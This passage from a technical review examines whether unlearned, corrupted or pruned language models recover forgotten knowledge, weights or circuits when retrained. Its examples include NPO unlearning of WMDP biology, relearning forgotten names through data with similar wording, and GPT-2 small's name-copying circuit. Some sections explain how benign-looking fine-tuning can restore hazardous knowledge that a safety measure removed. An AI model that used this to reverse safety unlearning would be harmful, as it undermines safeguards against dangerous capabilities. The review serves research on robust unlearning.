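- The unlearning direction, θ_u − θ_o, is the unlearned model minus the original, which is the displacement d.
- The fine-tuning direction, θ_ft − θ_o, is the change that fine-tuning makes to the original model.
- The post-unlearning fine-tuning direction, θ_u^ft − θ_u, is the change that fine-tuning makes to the unlearned model, which is the recovery vector r.

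The cosines between them are:

| Directions compared | NPO | ILU |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the original | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the unlearned model | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning the original and fine-tuning the unlearned model | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The middle row is the most relevant to whether the model returns. Wang and colleagues interpret the −0.41 for NPO as movement against the unlearning direction, and the 0.09 for ILU as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the unlearning mostly intact. Both values are far outside the range that random vectors would produce in a model of this size.

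A negative sign means that recovery moved the model partly back towards its original weights, but not that it got close to them. For NPO, the cosine with −d is 0.41, which limits the return whatever the lengths of the vectors. The model's remaining distance from its original weights must be at least √(1 − 0.41²), or about 91 per cent, of the displacement. At that minimum, movement along −d would have undone about 17 per cent of the displacement. If the recovery vector were more than 82 per cent as long as the displacement, the model would end up further from its original weights than it was before fine-tuning. The ILU model must have moved away from the original, since its recovery vector has a small positive component along d.

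The other rows are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat alignment with the fine-tuning direction of the original model as a move towards undoing the unlearning. ILU's cosine of 0.36 is higher than NPO's 0.16, so by that standard ILU should be more fragile, yet it resists fine-tuning better. The value of −0.92 is also surprising. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a fine-tuning task as unrelated to the forget set if the weight changes for the two are nearly at right angles. Strong opposition between unlearning and fine-tuning suggests either that the task was related or that unlearning disturbed something more general, which most fine-tuning would repair. Wang and colleagues do not name the fine-tuning dataset used in this analysis, so it is hard to tell which.

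The NPO model's behaviour had also recovered only in part. Wang and colleagues measure forgetting as one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The score was 0.36 for the original model and 0.52 after NPO. During later fine-tuning on six ordinary tasks, the NPO model's score averaged 0.47, while the ILU model's stayed at 0.56. When they instead trained the NPO model on 60 examples from the forget set, its score fell to 0.37, almost the original value. This would have been the best case for examining the weights, because the behaviour had returned, but the direction analysis covers only ordinary fine-tuning.

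The experiment also included the fine-tuned original model as a control, but the cosines do not show whether the fine-tuned unlearned model ended up in the same place.

### Relearning data that share a sentence pattern

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why unrelated data can bring back forgotten knowledge. The researchers tested whether it matters more that the relearning data share the forgotten material's topic or its form. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then made it unlearn ten of them. The target questions gave details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth, and asked for the author's full name.

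One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. Yoon and colleagues scored the similarity between sentences from 0 to 1, based on how many single-character edits it takes to turn one into the other. The questions about different authors were more similar to the target set (0.45) than those about the same authors (0.23).

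The questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on them restored names, while even long training on the questions about the same authors restored none, though that set often contained the missing names. As a control, Yoon and colleagues gave both sets to a model trained without the forgotten authors. It produced none of the target names after up to 47 steps of training, so the data did not supply the answers.

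Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to the gradients. In the unlearned model, they compared the average weight change that each relearning set would cause with the change that the target set itself would cause. The cosine similarity was substantially higher for the questions with the same form, under all three unlearning methods they tried. Training on one author's name therefore moved the weights in much the same direction as training on another's. This corresponds to overlapping inputs in a linear model, and it may be why clauses with shared variables recovered more easily in the logic networks.

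The shared part seems to be the wording of the answer. Unlearning raised the model's error on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than on the names themselves. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90 per cent of the time. They then paraphrased the target questions in many ways before unlearning, which cut their similarity to the relearning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrases, relearning no longer brought back any names. This intervention is stronger evidence for the role of wording than the gradient comparison alone.

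In a test closer to real use, Yoon and colleagues made Zephyr-7B-beta unlearn biology articles. They then trained it on passages from one article with the key terms replaced by nonsense. For example, an enzyme family became "granular heliocentric". About 24 training steps almost completely restored the model's answers on the original passage. But the altered text kept whole phrases and the name of the main enzyme, so the test could not separate the effect of sentence structure from that of topic.

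Two later papers explain the same mechanism mathematically. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how strongly a training step on one example affects the model's predictions on another, and shows how training on related data can make forgotten answers more probable. It covers knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, such as facts about the invented authors, but not knowledge from initial training. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses a linear approximation to calculate the effect in models that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object. These triples cannot be paraphrased, so the remedy that worked for questions about authors cannot be used.

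Aligned gradients explain why recovery starts, but they don't show whether it ends at the original weights. Yoon and colleagues compared the relearning gradients with those of the target set, but didn't compare either with the direction back to the original weights. Another of their results suggests that an exact return is unnecessary. They made the model unlearn the authors by changing all its weights, then relearn with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction has low rank, so it can change each weight matrix in only a few independent directions and generally cannot cancel a change that training has made to the full matrix. The model still recovered the names, and did so faster than when all the weights could change, although the learning rate for LoRA was also 50 times higher.

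## GPT-2 small: a corrupted circuit that re-forms after retraining

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, tested whether a circuit, rather than the weights, would return in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings until it did badly at a simple task, then retrained it on sentences with correct endings. Its attention heads returned to their old roles but performed them more strongly than before.

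### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this kind of prediction indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does it. They measured the model's success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. The difference averages about 3.55 in GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

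GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and 26 of them do most of the work on this task. The main groups are:

- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, use that signal to steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output, which raises its logit. One of them is L9H9, head 9 in layer 9.
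- Negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The circuit also has backup heads. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads took over. They identified eight of these backup name movers, which are hard to detect in an undamaged model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares methods for telling the eight apart from other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time scored 0.60, while comparing the network before and after removing the name movers scored 0.94. A circuit diagram based on the undamaged model could therefore miss a change in the backups.

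### Path patching and cross-model patching

To find the circuit, Wang, Variengien and colleagues developed path patching, which measures how much one part of a network directly affects another. For the effect of L9H9 on the output, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give L9H9 its output from the altered version and hold all the other heads at their original outputs.
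3. Save the value that reaches the receiver, which here is the final state from which the model computes its logits.
4. Run the original sentence once more with that value in place at the receiver, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with its normal value.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks any influence that L9H9 has through them. If the logit difference drops sharply, the direct path matters. With this test, the researchers found three name movers, and two negative name movers for which the logit difference rose instead. They then made the name movers the receivers, found four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards through the network.

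To check the result, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value. The circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, some removals affected the circuit and the full model very differently, which shows that even the reference circuit for this task is incomplete.

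*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which compares two models on the same sentence, whereas path patching compares two sentences in one model. The researcher runs both models, copies one component's activation from the first model into the same place in the second, and lets the second finish its computation. If the second model's performance moves towards that of the first, the copied activation accounts for some of the difference between them.

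Prakash and colleagues used this to explain why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic raised its accuracy at tracking which object was in which box from 66 to 82 per cent. They took the outputs of the fine-tuned model's heads that fetch the object's name and transplanted them into the original model, which then performed as well as the fine-tuned one. This works only if both models encode information in compatible ways, as these evidently did.

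### Corrupting the circuit

Chhabra and colleagues made several altered versions of the name task, each with 6,360 sentences. To disrupt copying, they ended each sentence in the name-moving dataset with a random name that had not appeared earlier in the sentence, as in "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie". After three epochs (passes through the data), the name movers no longer copied the right name. Chhabra and colleagues traced the damage to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered attention away from both names.

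The behaviour had not fully disappeared by then, however. On a sentence about John and Mary, the model still ranked "Mary" first with a logit of 21.70, but "Elizabeth", a name not in the sentence, was close behind at 21.40. The preference for "Mary" disappeared only with longer training.

The subject-duplication dataset, which ended each sentence with the repeated name ("Mark gave flowers to Mark"), did much more damage. In five epochs the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06, which makes the wrong name more than 60,000 times as likely as the right one. The name movers now raised the repeated name's logit and lowered the other name's. The negative name movers also switched, and suppressed the repeated name. Removing the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference.

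When Chhabra and colleagues transplanted attention patterns from this suppressed model into the original, the heads with the largest effects were mostly those of the known circuit. They conclude that the corruption altered existing mechanisms and added no new ones. However, at least one head outside the original circuit, L8H11, began copying the repeated name. Transplanting this head's attention pattern lowered the original model's performance, but transplanting its output raised it, so the evidence on this head depends on the method.

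A third dataset replaced the second mention of the subject with a new name, as in "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca". Training on it did not significantly change the mechanisms, so the model had nothing to relearn.

### L9H9 at the three checkpoints

Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the two suppressed models on correct sentences, for three epochs after name-moving corruption and five after subject duplication. The role of L9H9 changed as follows:

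| Checkpoint | Name-moving dataset | Subject-duplication dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Copies the right name | Copies the right name |
| Suppressed model | No longer copies it | Promotes the repeated name and suppresses the right one |
| Relearned model | Copies the right name, more strongly than at first | Copies the right name, more strongly than at first |

Other heads recovered in the same way. The paper's appendix has a circuit diagram for each relearned model, and the one for the name-moving dataset marks several components that the original circuit lacked. On their own, the two circuits achieve 95 and 96 per cent of their models' performance. These faithfulness scores show that each diagram describes its own model well, but they don't measure how closely it resembles the original circuit.

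The increase in strength, which Chhabra and colleagues call amplification, is not a result of corruption. The same thing happens when they fine-tune the original model directly on correct sentences:

| Epochs on correct sentences | Logit difference of the model | Part that comes from heads new to the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 0.41 |

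After three epochs, the original heads alone would give a logit difference of about 9.3, well over twice what the whole model achieved before. Some backup name movers also became regular ones. For example, L10H10's direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Amplification doesn't require fine-tuning on sentences of this kind. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions reached a logit difference of 5.39, although one fine-tuned on Wikipedia text stayed at 3.46.

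The relearned model should be compared with an uncorrupted model fine-tuned on the same correct sentences. The corrupted and correct sentences differ only in the last word, so if GPT-2 were linear, retraining could reverse nearly all of the weight change caused by the corruption. But the original model gives the right name a probability of only about 49 per cent, so retraining would continue past the original weights to nearly the same point that the uncorrupted model reaches after fine-tuning.

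This is only a prediction, because GPT-2 is not linear and its training here was brief. Chhabra and colleagues do not report the logit differences of their relearned models. A logit difference near 11.56 after three epochs of retraining would suggest that the corruption had little lasting effect, while a much lower one would suggest that the model was still recovering.

### A second circuit, for comparing years

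For the greater-than task, Chhabra and colleagues could make this comparison, at least for behaviour. The model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and should choose a number above 32. The score is the total probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. To corrupt the model, they trained it on wars that ended before they began. Three epochs of each kind of training gave these results:

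| Model | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| Original model | about 84% |
| Original model fine-tuned on correct sentences | 95% |
| Suppressed model | −97% |
| Relearned model | 94% |

The relearned model thus behaves like the fine-tuned control and outperforms the original. But the relearned and control models both score close to the maximum, so their scores would probably have been similar even if the models worked differently inside.

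This circuit relies heavily on MLPs, which sit between the attention layers and process each word position separately. In the original model, the MLP in layer 9 favoured years later than the starting year. In the suppressed model, it favoured earlier years, and most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit. After retraining, the MLP favoured later years again, and heads such as L9H1 rejoined the circuit. This circuit alone produced 88 per cent of the total probability difference.

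L9H1 passes on information about the starting year. Fine-tuning the original model on correct sentences roughly doubled the strength of this signal, from 17.31 to 36.72. Chhabra and colleagues found a similar pattern of output in the relearned model but did not report a comparable figure for its strength.

### What "original mechanism" means here

Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the model relearns its original mechanism. Their evidence supports this in the sense that the same heads perform the same kind of function after retraining. That evidence consists of diagrams, plots of individual heads and the return of the behaviour. They do not report the distance between the relearned and original weights or a numerical overlap between the circuits.

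The recovery of a head's role also does not show that its own weights have recovered. L9H9's behavior depends on the signals it receives as well as on its weights, and in the name-moving case the problem came partly from the S-inhibition heads. Repairing those heads could restore L9H9's role without much change to L9H9 itself. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning, notes this limit of patching, which picks up differences from earlier in the network and cannot isolate the weight changes responsible.

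In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give an example of how one change can disable many memories at once. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers resembled those for the second group. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued, although those facts never reappeared in the data. Fine-tuning had pushed the old facts' representations in a common direction but barely changed their positions relative to each other. As the model learned the new facts, most of the shift reversed.

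Behaviour can also recover when almost none of a weight change is reversed. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights researchers had edited to change their behaviour. It measures recovery with a "reversal fraction", which is the fraction of displacement undone. In six runs, the edit stopped the weights from writing to one direction. The part of the later fine-tuning update that acted on this direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the change that would have reversed the edit. The same calculation for GPT-2 small would show how much of the corruption retraining undid.

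Even the return of the same heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because models fine-tuned from a common starting point tend to use the same heads. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compares three models that learned harmful behaviour in separate fine-tuning runs from the same base model. Three of the five most important heads were the same in all three models, although none was relearning anything. According to *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the attention heads that make some chat models follow misleading cues already attend to those cues before chat training. L9H9 may likewise be the easiest head to adapt for copying names. A never-trained control would help settle this.

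### Automated methods and larger models

Chhabra and colleagues did not report a circuit overlap, but that figure would need a baseline too. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of parts that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks within the same model. In the Gemma-2 models, circuits found by an automated method had overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for logic puzzles and for indirect object identification were identical. At the level of single neurons, nearly all the overlaps were 0.19 or less. A circuit of heads and layers could therefore look unchanged even if the model now used it differently.

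Connections between components vary more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the connections that matter for different versions of the same task. An overlap of 0.6 between an original and a relearned model could therefore be a good match for connections but a poor one for heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that the circuit can also change with how researchers define the network's parts, select connections and measure faithfulness.

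For the greater-than task, Chhabra and colleagues used an automated method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients instead of patching the connections one by one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, applied the same method to models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on mathematical tasks that the models did badly at first, rather than corrupting and then retraining them. During fine-tuning, the connections in the circuits changed two to three times as much as the components did. They suggest that earlier studies found more stable circuits because the models could already do the task.

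Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, do report how much the new circuit overlaps with the original, for a chat model with 3 billion weights. They trained the model on science questions in two ways: to imitate correct answers, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answering correctly. The original circuit for chemistry questions contained 297 heads, or 52 per cent of the model's heads. The new circuit contained 52 per cent of those 297 heads after imitation training and 68 per cent after reinforcement learning.

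Much of this overlap would occur by chance. The circuit after imitation training had about 265 of the model's 576 heads, and that many heads picked at random would include about 46 per cent of the original circuit. For reinforcement learning, the chance level is about 51 per cent, but the overlap is clearer evidence of preservation.

During reinforcement learning, the share of original heads in the circuit fell to 69.8 per cent after one epoch, then rose to 72.5 per cent after the second. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued training restored parts of the circuit. But the rise was about eight heads in a single model, and they did not suppress a capability and then train it back.

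GPT-2 small and its two tasks also make it relatively easy for the original circuit to return. The missing name is already in the sentence, so the model only needs to copy it, and training on the corrupted sentences redirected this copying without removing the components that do it. The result may be different for facts that a model must recall from its weights, or for a capability whose components researchers have deleted. After pruning, for instance, a concept can reappear in neurons that did not originally represent it.

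## Pruned concept neurons: a capability that comes back in other places

Pruning removes parts of a network, usually by setting their weights to zero. A network that then regains a capability may have to use the parts that remain. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, gave early evidence that this happens. They pruned three language models by removing the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names, then retrained the models and found other neurons responding to place names. Some individual neurons clearly changed, but the evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers is weaker.

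### Removing and relearning place names

The three models were DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. The first two are compact versions of the language models BERT and GPT-2, with 66 and 82 million weights. Lo and colleagues describe their GPT-2 as having 1.5 billion weights, but their results cover only 12 layers, which matches GPT-2 small. The procedure was:

1. Fine-tune the model for three epochs on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places, organizations and other things in news text.
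2. Rank all the model's neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words. A neuron here is one of the 768 values in a layer's output.
3. Set the weights of the top half to zero.
4. Retrain the model on the same task for up to eight epochs, and rank the neurons again along the way.

The ranking method comes from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021). Each neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activation on place names and its average on other words. A neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words scores 0.7, and so does one with the averages reversed.

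Concept saliency scores a neuron by its position in this ranking. Lo and colleagues divide the ranked list into groups of 100, and the top group gets the maximum score of 1.0. Because saliency compares a neuron with the rest of its model, it can rise even if the neuron's own response doesn't change.

### How far performance recovered

Lo and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of actual names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The averages over three runs, for all types of name, were:

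| Stage | DistilBERT, concept pruning | DistilGPT2, concept pruning | DistilGPT2, random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT almost completely lost the ability and regained most of it within two epochs. In one run, its score on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and recovered to 0.955. Its overall score fell just as far, so the pruning damaged much more than its recognition of place names. Pruning a random half of DistilBERT's neurons might have had the same effect, but Lo and colleagues report random pruning only for DistilGPT2.

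In DistilGPT2, random pruning did far more damage than concept pruning. Lo and colleagues say they would expect this, because random neurons probably don't represent coherent concepts that matter for the task. But that reasoning implies the opposite, since if the model relied most on the top-ranked neurons, removing them should have hurt it more. DistilGPT2 also ended above its original score after both kinds of pruning. It evidently hadn't finished training after three epochs, so part of the improvement was new learning.

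The speed of recovery is hard to interpret too. The pruned models took two epochs to recover, while the original training on the task took only three. Lo and colleagues also didn't compare them with a model that had never learned the task, so we can't tell how much of a head start the pruned models had.

### Which layers hold the concept afterwards

Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from later layers towards earlier ones. They call a neuron salient if its saliency is above 0.5. The table below shows what percentage of DistilBERT's salient neurons were in each layer before pruning and after retraining. Layer 0 holds the input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the six main layers process them. The middle column can be calculated from the first because every layer began with 768 neurons and pruning removed the salient half.

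| Layer | Salient neurons, original model | Neurons left after pruning | Salient neurons, relearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 16.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 22.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

The largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 4. However, pruning alone changes the ranking. Suppose a neuron in a late layer scores 0.9 and one in an early layer scores 0.3. If pruning silences the first, the second rises in the ranking even though its response hasn't changed. As long as the pruned neurons stay silent, the remaining neurons, most of which are in layers 0 to 3, will fill the top half of the new ranking whatever they learn.

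The middle column is therefore a fairer baseline than the first. Compared with it, the relearned model has more of its salient neurons in layers 4 to 6 and fewer in layers 0 to 3. This suggests that relearning favoured the later layers, within the limits of what pruning had left there. A ranking made between pruning and retraining would test this directly, but the paper's layer tables don't include one.

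After two epochs of retraining, four of the five most salient neurons were still late in the network, in layer 6, judging by their numbering. When Lo and colleagues repeated the experiment with people's names, average saliency after retraining was still highest in layer 6, at 0.872, compared with 0.797 in layers 4 and 5 and 0.759 in layer 3. So in DistilBERT the concept appears to have spread more evenly across the middle and later layers without leaving the later ones.

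The pattern was weaker in a test with narrower concepts. Lo and colleagues pruned the neurons most salient for the United States, Mexico and Canada, then looked for the broader concept of North America. After retraining, average saliency was only 0.45 to 0.65 in most layers. It had fallen sharply in layer 6 and risen in layer 5.

In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread almost evenly over the layers. The last layer's share rose from 0.8 to 11.2 per cent, the largest of any layer, which is the opposite of a move towards earlier layers. Pruning had removed very few of that layer's neurons.

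The results for DistilGPT2 contradict each other. The concept-pruning and random-pruning experiments both began with a DistilGPT2 fine-tuned in the same way, so the salient neurons should have nearly the same distribution across layers before pruning. But the last layer starts with 25.8 per cent of them in the concept-pruning experiment and 7.0 per cent in the random-pruning experiment. After retraining, the figures are 7.8 and 28.3 per cent, respectively. One of the two tables may have its columns swapped. If it is the concept-pruning table, the concept moved towards the last layer of DistilGPT2, as it did in GPT-2.

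### Neurons that respond to old and new concepts

Lo and colleagues also examined which words individual neurons respond to. This evidence is more direct because it doesn't depend on how a neuron ranks against others. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to surnames, including "Wilcox", "Navarro" and "Peterson". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague".

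Concept similarity measures how much a neuron's concept has changed. Lo and colleagues take the five words that activate the neuron most before pruning and the five that activate it most after retraining. They convert each word into a vector with Word2Vec, which gives words with related meanings similar vectors. They average the vectors in each set and calculate the cosine between the two averages. They count the old and new concepts as related if the cosine is above 0.5.

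In DistilBERT, neurons that had become highly salient for place names also tended to have high similarity scores. Lo and colleagues suggest that these neurons were "primed" to take over the concept because they already represented something close to it, but they warn that the relationship is loose and that both scores vary widely. In DistilGPT2, most neurons had a similarity above 0.5 regardless of their saliency. A high score isn't enough to show that a neuron took over a related concept, because a neuron that hadn't changed at all would have a similarity of 1.

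The results for people's names fit the explanation poorly. After eight epochs, average similarity was lower in each successive layer, from 0.925 in layer 0 to 0.043 in layer 6, which had the highest average saliency. At least at the level of whole layers, the concept was strongest where neurons had changed the most.

Lo and colleagues also argue that the neurons became polysemantic, which means that they respond to several distinct concepts. Neuron 4148 in layer 5 of DistilBERT is their main example:

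| Stage | Words that activate neuron 4148 most |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| After 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

The neuron combines old words with new ones related to places. But five words are a small sample, and "Egyptian" was related to a place from the start. "Bronze" was missing from the lists at two, four and six epochs, so its return may be noise. Lo and colleagues write in the published abstract that the findings "suggest" polysemantic capacities, while an earlier version used "demonstrates".

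### Whether pruned neurons can recover

Pruning makes a return to the original solution less likely because it removes the neurons that were part of that solution. Other kinds of suppression can leave the original components in place. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes unlearned models in which some neurons learn to suppress the output of knowledge the model still has, so retraining may only need to undo the suppression. Similarly, the attention heads that Chhabra and colleagues saw re-form in GPT-2 small had weights that were altered but not removed.

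A linear model shows how the outcome depends on whether the pruned weights can change. Suppose the original weights are (2, 1), the relearning input is (1, 1) and the target is 3. Pruning sets the first weight to zero, which leaves (0, 1). If both weights can change, gradient descent adds 1 to each and stops at (1, 2), so the first weight regains half its original value. If the first weight must stay at zero, only the second changes and the model ends at (0, 3). It outputs the target, but it is now 2.8 from its original weights, further than the 2.0 after pruning.

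In a network with hidden layers, pruned neurons can stay at zero even if training is free to change them. For example, if a network computes w₂w₁x, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If pruning sets only w₁ to zero, w₁ still gets a gradient through w₂ and can grow back. If pruning sets both to zero, both gradients are zero and neither weight changes.

Lo and colleagues don't say whether they zeroed the pruned neurons' incoming weights, outgoing weights or both, and they don't mention freezing those weights during retraining. Their captions suggest that the pruned neurons stayed inactive. For example, a plot that includes the model retrained on people's names uses black for pruned neurons that "do not activate on non-null tokens". The layer percentages are harder to reconcile with this. If half of all DistilBERT's neurons count as salient after retraining, about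 430 are in layer 5, where pruning had left only about 257. Either some pruned neurons regained the concept or Lo and colleagues calculated the percentages in another way.

Other designs remove this doubt by preventing the pruned neurons from recovering. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sets chosen neurons to zero and uses a mask to keep them there during retraining. Structural pruning deletes neurons altogether, so retraining cannot reinstate them and has to adjust the rest of the network, as *Neuroplasticity in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Any recovery must then come from other neurons, but that doesn't show where the concept would go if the pruned neurons could also be retrained.

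### Whether salient neurons do the work

High saliency shows that a neuron's activation differs between place names and other words, but the model may not use that difference. Antverg and Belinkov tested this in a multilingual version of BERT, using grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. In most cases they could zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons without affecting the model's output. Zeroing neurons from the bottom of the ranking sometimes affected the output more than zeroing them from the top.

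They had more success when they shifted activations towards the average for another value of the attribute. In one layer, shifting the 50 neurons most salient for gender in Spanish turned 49 per cent of the model's predictions into errors. Most of these, 37 per cent of all predictions, were the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 neurons caused errors in only 1 per cent. Of the three ranking methods they compared, the one Lo and colleagues later adopted was best at finding neurons the model used, but it also picked neurons used for other attributes.

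A neuron with a high score isn't necessarily useful, either. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing some of the most influential neurons improved performance on unfamiliar types of data.

Lo and colleagues checked their saliency measure by looking at which words activate neurons with different scores, but the results give it only modest support. A neuron with a score of 0.810 responded to "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian", but the one with a perfect score of 1.000 responded to "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe". A stronger test would be to shift the activations of the newly salient neurons in the retrained model and see whether the model starts to label places as something else.

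### Later work on removed components

More recent studies show that networks can recover without their original components, but they don't test whether concepts move to earlier layers. *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used the language model OLMoE to imitate language loss after brain injury. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each word. The researchers overwrote the experts most important for grammar with random weights, froze them and retrained the others on everyday dialogue. Accuracy on grammar fell from 75.4 to 57.4 per cent, then rose to 65.4 per cent. After similar damage to the experts for meaning, the score fell from 0.569 to 0.089 and recovered only to 0.210.

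Training on examples from the tests themselves brought both scores above their original level, to 98.9 per cent for grammar and 0.619 for meaning. But an undamaged model might have gained as much from that training. Any recovery also had to happen outside the frozen experts, and the researchers did not map which experts took over.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) decided in advance where a capability would be stored. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and let text labelled as biology update only a reserved part of each layer, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text until the model predicted biology text as well as one trained on everything:

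| How the model lost or lacked biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied after ordinary training | 50 |
| Reserved parts set to zero | 350 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology or related subjects | 350 |

The pruned model thus had no clear head start over models that had never trained on biology articles. This suggests that when a pruned model does recover quickly, it draws on knowledge in its remaining neurons. Shilov and colleagues did not examine where the biology knowledge was stored after relearning.

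Some of that remaining knowledge could be a copy that existed before pruning, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, in which case the concept would not have moved. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) checks for such copies without retraining. After removing the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things in four models, it repeats the search in the rest of each model and finds almost nothing that can do the task. The search could still have missed a larger, more diffuse backup. Lo and colleagues do not report such a check, so some of the neurons they describe as relearning place names may have already represented them before pruning.

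Pruned models can also regain a concept in its original location. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) restores pruned concepts in image generators by estimating the missing weights.

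## Unlearned language models: activations before and after relearning

Unlearning, unlike pruning, usually removes no part of a network, so the original activations could in principle return exactly. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, recording the activations of original, unlearned and relearned language models on the same texts. When unlearning by gradient ascent was mild enough for relearning to restore accuracy, relearning also reversed most of the measured shift in activations. Most of the shift remained when accuracy stayed near zero after relearning. However, their measures capture only some of the ways two models can differ.

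### Models, requests and relearning data

The two main models were Yi-6B, with about 6 billion weights, and Qwen-2.5-7B, with about 7 billion. The unlearning targeted computer code and abstracts of scientific papers in Yi-6B, and mathematics problems in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Xu and colleagues mainly compared six unlearning methods. The first used gradient ascent alone, the second added ordinary training on the retain set, and the third instead added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. Two more used negative preference optimization (NPO), one with the same penalty and one without. The sixth trained the model on random labels. They also tested four newer methods, including representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the activations on the forget set towards a random target.

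Xu and colleagues gave each model either a single unlearning request or a series of up to 100, each with its own data to forget. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on the forget set, retained data or unrelated text. In most tests, they matched the amount of relearning data to the size of the unlearning requests.

### What the measures register

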